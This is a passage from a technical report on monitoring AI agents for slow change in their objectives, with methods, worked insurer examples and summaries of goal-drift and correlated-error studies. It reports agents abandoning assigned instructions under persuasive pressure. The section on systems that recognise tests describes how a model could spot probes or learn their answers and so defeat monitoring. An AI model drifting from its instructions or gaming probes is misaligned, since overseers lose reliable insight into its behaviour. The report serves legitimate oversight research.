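Here $u_t$ is the value of the choice in period $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of one more credit in that period. In words, an alternative can't be worth more than the actual choice plus the value of the extra credits it would have used. In the example, the two inequalities are $u_{\text{Dec}} \le u_{\text{Jan}} - 3\lambda_{\text{Jan}}$ and $u_{\text{Jan}} \le u_{\text{Dec}} - 3\lambda_{\text{Dec}}$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_{\text{Jan}} + \lambda_{\text{Dec}})$, which is impossible because $\lambda_{\text{Jan}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{Dec}}$ are both positive.

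The same theorem has a version without unknown numbers, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a chain of choices ranks one bundle at least as high as another, the first must not have been strictly cheaper than the second when the system chose the second. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that a standard linear program can check $N$ observations with $N^2$ inequalities and $2N$ unknowns. Two years of weekly data would need 10,816 inequalities, which is easy for a computer. When the data pass, the method also constructs an objective that fits them, but any rescaling that keeps the same order fits equally well.

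Behaviour can change just as much without the choices contradicting each other. Suppose the agents had chosen 5 units of speed and 2 of thoroughness in January, and 2 of speed and 5 of thoroughness in December. Each choice would have cost 12 credits in the other month, more than the budget. A single objective explains both choices, because the agents bought more of whatever had become cheaper. A control chart would sound an alarm whether or not the choices were contradictory.

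An analyst should run the test on each period separately before pooling them.

| Baseline alone | Later period alone | Both together | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | One objective can explain everything, or the data are too weak to show a conflict |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | No single objective fits both periods |
| Fails | Passes or fails | Fails | The choices were inconsistent from the start, so the pooled failure is no evidence of a change |

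### When a pass or a failure misleads

Passing the test can be very weak evidence that the objective has stayed the same. On the January and December budgets, the choices contradict each other only if the January choice has more than 3 units of thoroughness and the December choice has more than 3 units of speed. An agent that picked points on each budget line at random would meet each condition a third of the time, so it would pass the test eight times out of nine. With twenty such pairs of budgets, the test would catch this agent at least 90% of the time.

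The test has no power if costs and budget stay the same. Suppose the agents move from 1 unit of speed and 4 of thoroughness to 5 units of speed and 2 of thoroughness at January's costs. Both choices cost 9 credits, so an objective that scores them equally explains the data. A stricter version of the test forbids such ties, but it treats any random variation in the choices as a contradiction.

The objective can also change without leaving a conflict in the records. In the earlier example of low offers, retraining replaced objective A, which always favours fair offers, with objective B, which favours low offers when few claimants contest. Objective B is consistent with every offer from the first week on, so the test passes despite the change.

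Failures can be misleading too, because of composition effects. Suppose the agents have always treated two kinds of claim differently:

| Invented insurer | January choice (speed, thoroughness) | December choice (speed, thoroughness) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious claims | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Simple claims | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |

Each row passes the test. If 70% of claims are suspicious in January and 30% in December, the average choice is (2.2, 3.4) in January and (3.4, 2.2) in December. Each average would have cost 7.8 credits in the other month, so the averages contradict each other even though the agents have not changed. The insurer should run the test separately for each kind of claim.

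### Finding the date of a change

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, extended Afriat's test to find when an objective changed. In their model, a system maximises some unknown utility $v(x)$ until an unknown time $\tau$, and maximises $v(x) + \alpha \cdot x$ from then on. The vector $\alpha$ is a bonus for each unit of each good. The data fit a change at $\tau$ if there are numbers $v_t$, $\lambda_t > 0$ and $\alpha$ that satisfy

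$$
\begin{aligned}
v_s &\le v_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) && \text{for } t < \tau,\\
v_s &\le v_t + (\lambda_t\, p_t - \alpha) \cdot (x_s - x_t) && \text{for } t \ge \tau,\\
\alpha_i &\le \lambda_t\, p_{t,i} && \text{for } t \ge \tau \text{ and every good } i.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Afriat's condition. After the change, the bonus accounts for part of each good's value, so the second line attributes only the remainder, $\lambda_t p_t - \alpha$, to the old utility. The third line requires that remainder to be nonnegative.

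The insurer's contradictory choices fit this model if the change came between January and December. One solution is a bonus of 1.8 for each unit of speed and 0.1 for each unit of thoroughness, with $\lambda_{\text{Jan}} = 0.5$, $\lambda_{\text{Dec}} = 1$, $v_{\text{Jan}} = 2$ and $v_{\text{Dec}} = 0$. Many other bonuses would work, so Aprem and Krishnamurthy pick the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives the least change that could explain the data.

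Noisy measurements may violate the inequalities at every candidate date $\tau$. The method therefore computes, for each date, the smallest allowance $\Phi_\tau$ that makes all the inequalities hold when added to each of them. It then chooses the date with the smallest allowance. A second test checks whether noise alone could require an allowance that large.

The same idea works for the single-objective test. In the January and December example, the inequalities hold only with an allowance of 3 credits. If the standard deviation of amounts between claims is 2.5 units and the insurer averages 25 claims a month, noise could produce a contradiction that large about 6% of the time. With 100 claims a month, the chance is about 1 in 7,000. Individual choices are often too erratic for a revealed-preference test, but averaging over many similar cases makes the test usable.

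Aprem and Krishnamurthy compared their method with a cumulative sum in 1,000 simulations. They gave the cumulative sum the utilities before and after the change, leaving only the date unknown, but gave their own method neither utility. They report comparable performance, which is impressive given that their method had less information. However, the simulated change had exactly the form that their method assumes.

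The test on real data used a 2005 game in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies while watching how many people searched for each one on Yahoo. Search counts served as the costs, and share prices as the amounts chosen. For the wireless technologies WiFi and WiMAX, a single utility fits the data from 1 to 17 April but not the full period to 29 April. The method dates the change to 18 April and puts the entire bonus on WiMAX, which matches Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip. One match in one month of data does not show how often the method would find a date when nothing had happened.

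Aprem and Krishnamurthy used a second dataset, on 7,605 YouTube videos over 15 periods, to test whether any single utility fits and to show how to compress very large datasets. They did not look for a change point in it. The compressed data passed the test with a probability of about 0.9, but with only 105 pairs of periods that could conflict, a pass is weak evidence unless random choices would usually have failed.

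The model's main limitation for slow drift is that it allows only one jump. If a bonus for speed grows slightly every week, the method still returns whichever single date fits least badly, and people may waste time looking for a cause there. It is safer to leave out the transition and pool only the baseline with the most recent period. If the choices never conflict, every date fits equally well, so the method can't identify when the change happened.

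### Inferring goals that vary over time

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward behind a series of actions. Most versions assume that the reward stays fixed, but Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let it vary. They describe the reward in situation $s$ at time $t$ as a weighted sum of a few goals:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{k,t}\, g_k(s), \qquad w_{k,t} = w_{k,t-1} + \varepsilon_{k,t}.$$

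Each $g_k$ assigns a reward to every situation for one goal, and the weights $w_{k,t}$ change by small random steps. An algorithm alternates between estimating the goals and estimating the weights until neither estimate changes much.

Ashwood and colleagues applied this to mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. From about 200 similar runs by thirsty mice, the method recovered two goals, reaching the water and going home. Water had the higher reward at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For mice that were not thirsty, the method found an "explore" goal instead of a water goal. In both groups, it predicted held-out runs much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

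An operator could apply this kind of model over weeks instead of seconds. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's agents have two goals, paying what is owed and saving money, and choose between a fair offer and one that is £50 lower. The model assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the log-odds of a low offer equal its reward minus that of the fair offer. If the share of low offers rises from 1.8% to 11.9% over a year, the log-odds rise from −4 to −2. A greater weight on saving money would explain this, but so would a smaller weight on paying what is owed, because every pound the insurer saves comes out of what it owes the claimant. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs cases where the options differ on only one goal, such as a choice between two equally good garages at different prices.

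*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that letting the reward vary over time worsens the usual ambiguity about rewards, which can then arise at every time step. The remedy is to assume some structure, such as few goals or few changes. Ashwood and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the situation, that goals are few and that weights change slowly. They also assume that the consequences of each action are known. If the insurer's agents wrongly came to expect cheaper repairs, they would offer less while pursuing the same objective, and the model would wrongly show a change in the objective.

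Smooth weights make sense for mice, because thirst and fatigue build up gradually, but less sense for software that a provider can replace abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets the reward switch between separate states, and Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, allow both switches and gradual change. Past decisions can also affect present ones. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, found that models without this dependence fit animal behaviour less well.

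An analyst who assumes the objective changed gradually will see a gradual trend even if the change was sudden, while assuming a sudden change can produce a specific date for a shift that was actually gradual. It therefore makes sense to fit both models and compare how well they predict decisions that weren't used to fit either one. Ashwood and colleagues needed over a hundred runs, which is a small number for an operator with 10,000 claims a week. A proper test of the method would use records from a system whose objective someone had deliberately changed, because nobody can check whether the goals it recovers for a mouse are correct.

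### Probe sets that force a conflict

Ordinary records may contain few cases in which two objectives would lead to different actions, but an operator can create such cases. A probe set is a fixed collection of test cases that an operator gives to a system repeatedly to compare its answers over time. To test the objective, the cases should force the system to choose between the stated goal and one that someone fears might replace it.

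Under objective B, a low offer is worth $3(1-c) - 7c = 3 - 10c$ if the claimant contests it with probability $c$, and a fair offer is worth 1. A low offer is therefore worth more than a fair one under B when $c$ is below 20%, but never under objective A. The insurer could make paired copies of old claims that differ only in a detail suggesting how likely the claimant is to contest, such as a solicitor's letter. Under A, both copies in a pair should get the same offer.

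Pairs also reduce noise, because the amount owed is the same in both copies. If the difference between the two offers in a pair has a standard deviation of £60, 400 pairs give a standard error of £3 for the mean difference. That is precise enough to detect the £10 gap from week 10 of the earlier underpayment example, which looked like noise in a sample of ordinary claims.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested which instructions coding agents abandon most readily when values conflict. They gave an agent 12 programming tasks in random order and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as to send user data without anonymising it so that the data would be more useful. For each pair of values, they tested both possible instructions, with and without code comments arguing for the opposite value, and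 ran each of the four combinations ten times per model. They used simple text searches to check whether the agent had followed its instruction.

Comparing runs with and without comments isolates the effect of pressure, and comparing the two directions shows what the model tends to favour. Without comments, GPT-5 mini almost never broke the instruction to send raw data, but it did so nearly every time when comments argued for privacy. It rarely drifted the other way, from privacy towards raw data. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, dropped privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

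The experiments without pressure also help distinguish a changed preference from poor performance. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke an instruction to write passwords into the code, even when no comments opposed it. A check using a language model didn't confirm that these violations were deliberate, so Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have just failed to follow the instruction. The results may not extend to other values, because the codebases were small, the choices were somewhat contrived, and all three pairs involved privacy or security.

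An operator could repeat such an experiment at intervals. For example, the invented insurer could tell its agents to prioritize either thoroughness or speed, then measure how often they break the instruction.

| Instruction and pressure | Broken in January | Broken in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thoroughness first, no pressure | 2% | 2% |
| Thoroughness first, notes urging speed | 10% | 35% |
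| Speed first, no pressure | 2% | 2% |
| Speed first, notes urging thoroughness | 30% | 12% |

In January, the agents gave up speed 20 percentage points more often than thoroughness. By December, they gave up thoroughness 23 points more often than speed. Checking whether they followed instructions under normal conditions would have given 2% throughout.

### The goal-drift experiments

Menon and colleagues took their stock-trading task from Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report*, in which four models were put in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had instructions to pursue either high profit or low emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails with arguments for the other goal but no order to switch.

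Their main score compares each run with an undisturbed baseline:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that served its assigned goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Each result averages 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With low emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues can't say whether the models preferred low emissions or whether the messages in favour of low emissions were more persuasive. Adding an explicit order to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly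 in every case.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit first, to fund a later switch to low emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. A second score measures this inaction as how much more of the final portfolio remains in the wrong stocks than in the baseline. The insurer's indicators should also cover omissions, such as claims that agents should have referred but didn't.

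Arike and colleagues then investigated why the agents drifted. Replacing the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main reason. Filling it with nonsense answers by the agent caused more drift, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a transcript by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet began to drift when it continued one by GPT-4o mini.

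The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested differed in how well they recovered after taking over from a drifted GPT-4o mini agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason before they answer, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return the portfolio to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the hardest test, with a long first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. Many of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

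The effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. The assigned goal is ethically worse, which may have influenced the models. The drift score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25. In this task, nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from a drifted agent, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

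Since all this drift occurs within single runs, an operator who wants to measure change over months would have to run the same scenarios every month on the current system, including its latest model, instructions, tools and stored notes. The operator could then apply the methods for detecting slow trends to the resulting time series of scores.

Suppose the invented insurer runs 20 scenarios a month and drift scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each monthly average then has a standard error of about 0.045, and the slope fitted to a year of averages has a standard error of about 0.004 a month. A rise of 0.015 a month would be clearly detectable after a year.

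The results on inherited drift suggest that agents at the insurer might imitate what they read in earlier agents' notes on a claim. To test for this, the insurer could run each probe twice, once with no notes and once with notes from that month's real claims. If only the score with notes rises, the notes are a more likely cause than the model.

### Systems without a stable objective

All these tests assume that a system's choices reveal an objective stable enough to compare over time. Early results were encouraging. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT budget decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food, and found its choices more consistent than those of human subjects. They measured consistency with Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the choices satisfy GARP (*When Experimental Economics Meets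 Large Language Models*, 2025). To compute it, an analyst ignores every alternative that would have cost more than a given fraction of the budget, and finds the largest fraction at which no contradictions remain. For the insurer's January and December choices, the index is 6/9, or 0.67.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's consistency scores averaged more than 0.997 in all four areas, though the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Chen and colleagues also found that consistency depended on how they worded the choices. *Revealed Rationality* reports that instructing a model to act as a particular kind of expert can reduce consistency substantially.

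*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examined twelve models choosing between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the options consistently and were all averse to risk, some much more than others. But the strength of their preferences could change when an option moved to another place in the list or when a plainly worse third option was added. These changes affected the final choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

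Probes on which the system is nearly indifferent between the options are the first to respond to a slight shift in its objective, but they also respond to irrelevant details. An operator should keep the wording fixed, randomise the order of the options, and run the whole set of probes twice in the same week to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

An operator with access to a model's internal scores can measure the strength of a preference directly. When the model chooses between two options at the standard randomness setting, the log-odds of picking the first equal the difference between their scores. If the difference shrinks from 4 to 3, the model picks the second option 4.7% of the time instead of 1.8%. An operator would need nearly 600 answers from each period to detect that change from the answers alone, but can see it immediately in the scores. Providers of proprietary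 models usually hide these scores, and a one-word answer may differ from what an agent would do after many steps of reasoning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that revealed-preference tests should serve as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function. A diagnostic is enough for monitoring. The efficiency index shows how well a single objective describes the choices. If the index is 0.98 for January, 0.97 for December and 0.80 for both together, pooling the months creates contradictions that neither had alone. If the index for individual months falls from 0.98 to 0.80, the agents have become less consistent, which is worth investigating even though no new objective has emerged.

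Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to show specified levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those targets. Operators could use the same technique to check their probes. The insurer, for example, could train a copy of its agents to put slightly more weight on saving money, keep the copy away from real claims, and see whether the probe set detects the difference.

### Systems that recognise a test

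A system may behave differently when a case looks like a test. Menon and colleagues noticed that in some transcripts models appeared to detect that they were being evaluated, and suggested that this could have affected which instructions the models followed. Krishnamurthy discusses how to design a radar that hides its utility from an observer, so in principle a system that recognises the probes can defeat these methods. The result can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. If probe cases enter the training data, the model can learn the expected answers to them and go on treating real cases as before.

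The best probes are copies of real cases with one detail changed, sent through the normal channels at normal times and blocked only just before money would move. The operator should keep the probes out of training data and hold back a second set for occasional use. If the agents do well on the familiar set and badly on the reserve set, they have probably adapted to the familiar probes.

Natural conflicts provide a check that no system can detect as artificial. When the charity that advised claimants closes, for example, claimants become less likely to contest offers in the towns it served, but not elsewhere. The insurer can compare what share of the amount owed agents pay in the two areas, before and after the closure. If that share falls only in the affected towns while the probe pairs still match, the insurer should trust the evidence from real claims and replace the probes.

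## Measuring change across many operators at once

Tests of one system's objective can't show whether different operators' systems are becoming more alike. Each operator's records may not show it either, because its averages can stay the same while outcomes across the ecosystem change.

Suppose everyone who needs a loan applies to the same three lenders, and each lender rejects 20% of applicants. If the lenders judge people independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants are rejected by all three. Over several years, the lenders come to rely on a credit score from the same supplier, until the score alone decides 37.5% of applications, with the same result at every lender, while they still judge the rest independently. Each lender still rejects 20% of both groups, but the share of applicants rejected by all three has risen to 0.375 × 20% + 0.625 × 0.8% = 8%.

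| Lenders that reject an applicant | Independent judgments | With the shared score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.2% | 62% |
| One | 38.4% | 24% |
| Two | 9.6% | 6% |
| All three | 0.8% | 8% |

With 100,000 applicants, the lenders send out 60,000 rejections in both cases. But the number of people who can't get a loan anywhere rises from 800 to 8,000, and the number who can choose among three offers also rises.

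### Measuring shared failures

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, developed a way to measure this. They record outcomes in a "failure matrix" with a row for each person and a column for each system. The entry $F_{ij}$ is 1 if system $j$ gets person $i$'s case wrong and 0 otherwise. A row of ones is a "systemic failure", a person whom every system fails. The observed share of such people among $N$, and the share that independent errors would produce, are

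$$O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} F_{ij}, \qquad E = \prod_j \bar f_j,$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the overall failure rate of system $j$. Outcomes are homogeneous if systemic failures, and cases that every system gets right, are both clearly more common than independent errors would make them.

At the three lenders, $O$ is ten times $E$ if every rejection counts as a failure. Strictly, a rejection is a failure only if the applicant would have repaid, which the lender rarely finds out.

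Toups and colleagues used data from HAPI, an audit that ran eleven datasets through commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered three systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces, and positive or negative opinions in text. In all eleven datasets, systemic failures were more common than they would be if the systems' errors were independent.

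| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected, $E$ | Observed, $O$ | $O/E$ | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (opinions) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 24% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 54% |
| WAIMAI (opinions) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 58% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |

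The ratio $O/E$ is a poor number to track over time, because it explodes when systems become accurate. The last column avoids this. The systems can't all fail on more cases than the best one does, so $O$ can't exceed the lowest failure rate, $f_{\min}$. The overlap is the distance from independence as a share of the largest possible distance:

$$\frac{O - E}{f_{\min} - E}.$$

By this measure, DIGIT and FLUENT are almost the same, although their ratios differ by a factor of fifty. For the three lenders, the overlap is (8 − 0.8)/(20 − 0.8) = 37.5%, which is the share of applications that the common score decides.

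Systemic failures, the cases every system gets wrong, hardly fell when a single system improved. A company could therefore truthfully report progress while the people whom no system served gained very little. Amazon's system reduced its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 texts that Baidu's and Google's systems also got wrong, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that both got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Almost two thirds of its corrections were on texts that both competitors already classified correctly. Averaged over all the improvements in the data, errors that both other systems also made were 27% of those the improving system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

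### Hard cases

Systems with nothing in common still tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of applicants have such poor finances that each of three lenders rejects 70% of them, and each rejects 3.3% of everyone else. Each lender's overall rejection rate is again 20%. All three reject 0.25 × 0.7³ = 8.6% of applicants, even though they judge each person independently. A joint rejection rate of 8% therefore doesn't prove that the lenders' models are alike.

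Toups and colleagues found that difficulty alone could explain their data only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. For images of faces, systemic failures were more common when human annotators disagreed about the emotion, but also occurred when nearly all agreed. The researchers kept independence as the baseline because what counts as hard depends on who is judging.

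The difficulty of the applications is less of a problem when measuring a trend in overlap than when measuring its level. If an auditor sends the same set of applications to all three lenders every year and the overlap rises, the applications can't have become harder. But in live data, a recession could raise the overlap through a composition effect, by bringing in more applicants with poor finances.

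Human decision-makers also make the same errors as one another. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions whose malignancy had been determined by biopsy. Both pairs shared more errors than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists shared more than the models did. For the models, the rate of shared errors was 8.2 percentage points above the independent baseline on the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two models and 656 images are a small basis for conclusions about medicine, but the result is a good reason to compute the overlap separately for each group. Because people share errors too, an ecosystem's baseline should date from before automation, if records from that time exist.

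### Correlated errors between language models

The HAPI systems predate current language models, which many operators now use for very different tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions with more answer options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

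Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, the regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. If the pattern holds in general, though, operators will become more alike as they upgrade to better models, even if none of them switch to a common supplier.

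Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. All the firms had the same job description, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for all of them. The simulation shows that firms choosing from many models can still reject many of the same applicants.

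*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made little difference. For human forecasters, the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, but this is true of human forecasters too.

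Each of these studies describes one point in time, so they don't show whether errors are becoming more correlated. To find out, someone would have to run the same probe set on the operators' current systems every few months.

### Measuring correlation from totals

The failure matrix requires someone to match records of the same person across operators, which competition and privacy law often make difficult. Totals are easier to share, and they contain information about correlation. If $n$ operators each report a number with standard deviation $s$, and the average correlation between pairs is $r$, the variance of the total is

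$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = n s^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big).$$

The formula adds up $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. With $n = 100$ and $r = 0.05$, the term in brackets is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the variance of the total is almost six times what it would be if the operators were independent.

Suppose 100 insurers are each the size of the invented one, so each one's weekly referral count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32 claims. If the counts are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about 320 claims. If the correlation between each pair of insurers rises to 0.05, the total's standard deviation increases to about 780, although each insurer's own count varies as much as before. Detecting that correlation with 80% probability would take about 60 years of weekly data from two insurers, but only three months of weekly totals from all 100.

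In practice, operators differ in size, so each should first subtract its own baseline average and divide by its own baseline standard deviation. Then $s = 1$, and

$$\hat r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)/n - 1}{n-1}.$$

The same quantities show how many independent operators the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}.$$

The 100 insurers would be equivalent to 16.8 independent ones. If $r$ stayed at 0.05, adding more insurers could never raise that number above 1/0.05 = 20. The three language models in the forecasting study, with an average correlation of 0.77, are equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a related argument about extreme losses. They argue that when many AI agents share one model, adding more agents doesn't dilute their common exposure to it.

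Totals also reveal slow drift that operators share. If all 100 insurers' referral rates fell by 0.02 percentage points a week, the expected fall in the total would reach three standard deviations in week 5 with independent chance variation across insurers, or in week 12 with a correlation of 0.05. For a single insurer, it would take 49 weeks. Shared drift also inflates the variance, so an analyst should remove any trend from the totals before estimating $r$.

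The total can't show why operators' counts move together. A storm that sends complicated claims to every insurer in the same week raises $r$ just as a shared model would. The insurers could remove the predictable effect of weather from their counts, or group themselves by model provider and compute a separate total for each group. If the correlation rises only among insurers that use the same provider, the weather is an unlikely explanation.

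Operators can use secure aggregation to calculate a total without revealing their own numbers. For example, two insurers can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. If every pair does this, each published figure is meaningless by itself, but the random numbers cancel in the total.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, proposes this method for investment platforms, with additional random noise in the published total to protect individual clients. If the noise has a known variance $\sigma_v^2$, the analyst subtracts it. For $T$ independent periods, the relative standard error of the estimated $n_{\text{eff}}$ is then about

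$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_v^2\, n_{\text{eff}}}{n^2}\right).$$

Without added noise, a year of weekly totals gives an error of about 20%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 barely affects an estimate from 2,000 clients with a correlation of 0.3, but it would make the estimate from the 100 insurers about five times less precise. Added noise therefore works well for large populations of clients but not for small groups of companies.

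### A fragility index for AI investment agents

Kohli, an independent researcher, studied when AI agents that manage household investments would make a falling market fall further. Large-scale data on their combined trading don't exist yet, so he built a simulation using 33 years of real returns on 20 large American shares. One provider handled 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, the agents' opinions about shares were equivalent to those of only about two independent investors, however many clients they served.

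Automatic rules, rather than this similarity of opinion, caused market-wide selling. Agents with the same opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. They all sold at once because of rules such as one that reduces a client's holdings when prices become volatile and one that halves them after a loss of more than 15%. Varying the settings of these rules between clients cut the worst falls by about half, while spreading clients over ten equal providers left them unchanged.

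Kohli measures these falls by the size of the five-day drop caused by the agents that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. This grew from 0.62% of the index when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.16% when they managed 15%. Annual volatility, which regulators already watch, hardly changed, rising from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15%.

His fragility index combines quantities that a regulator could obtain without seeing any client's account:

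$$FI = 10^4\,\frac{\hat Y\,\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{sd}(q)}}{1-\hat\kappa}.$$

Here $q$ is the agents' daily net buying or selling as a share of that day's trading volume, $\hat\sigma$ is the market's daily volatility, and $\hat Y$ measures how strongly trades move prices. The feedback term $\hat\kappa$ is the product of two slopes, one for how much agents sell after a fall and one for how much their selling lowers the price. If a 1% fall leads agents to sell 2% of daily volume, and that lowers the price by a further 0.1%, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.1. With $\hat Y = 1$, daily volatility of 1.2% and $\mathrm{sd}(q)$ of 4%, the index is 24/0.9, or about 27.

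To calibrate the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with widely varying settings. He measured each one over two and a half years and used the result to forecast the worst falls in the next two and a half years. He fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80. In the results below, a score of 1 means a perfect forecast and 0 means a forecast no better than always predicting the average.

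| Measured in the first half | Accuracy of the forecast ($R^2$) |
| --- | --- |
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the feedback term | 0.56 |
| Size of swings in agents' trading, $\mathrm{sd}(q)$ | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

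The correlation between trades, $r$, is easy to estimate from totals, but it predicted almost nothing by itself because it doesn't reflect how much the agents trade or how strongly the market reacts. Anyone who tracks $r$ should therefore also track the size of the swings in the total. The feedback term didn't improve the forecast here either, though Kohli expects it to matter more if feedback becomes much stronger.

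The forecasts were off by 0.39 percentage points on average, compared with a median fall of 0.87%, so the index is useful for ranking economies but imprecise about any one of them. The test also favored the index, because both the index and the simulated markets use the rule that price impact grows with the square root of trading.

Kohli acknowledges several limits of the index. It doesn't detect crowding into individual shares, which would require separate totals for each share. The conversion from the index to expected losses depends on the simulation and would need re-estimating once real trading data exist. The price-impact figure $\hat Y$ is also uncertain. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation includes no other traders who anticipate the agents' selling or profit from buying when they sell.

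Provider concentration also affects how much harm a single faulty or compromised model can do. When Kohli fed misleading information to the agents of one provider for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served about 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. An authority worried about this harm should still count how many clients use each model.

### Algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations

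The best study of evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which examined what happened after pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had prices for the whole country from January 2016 to December 2018.

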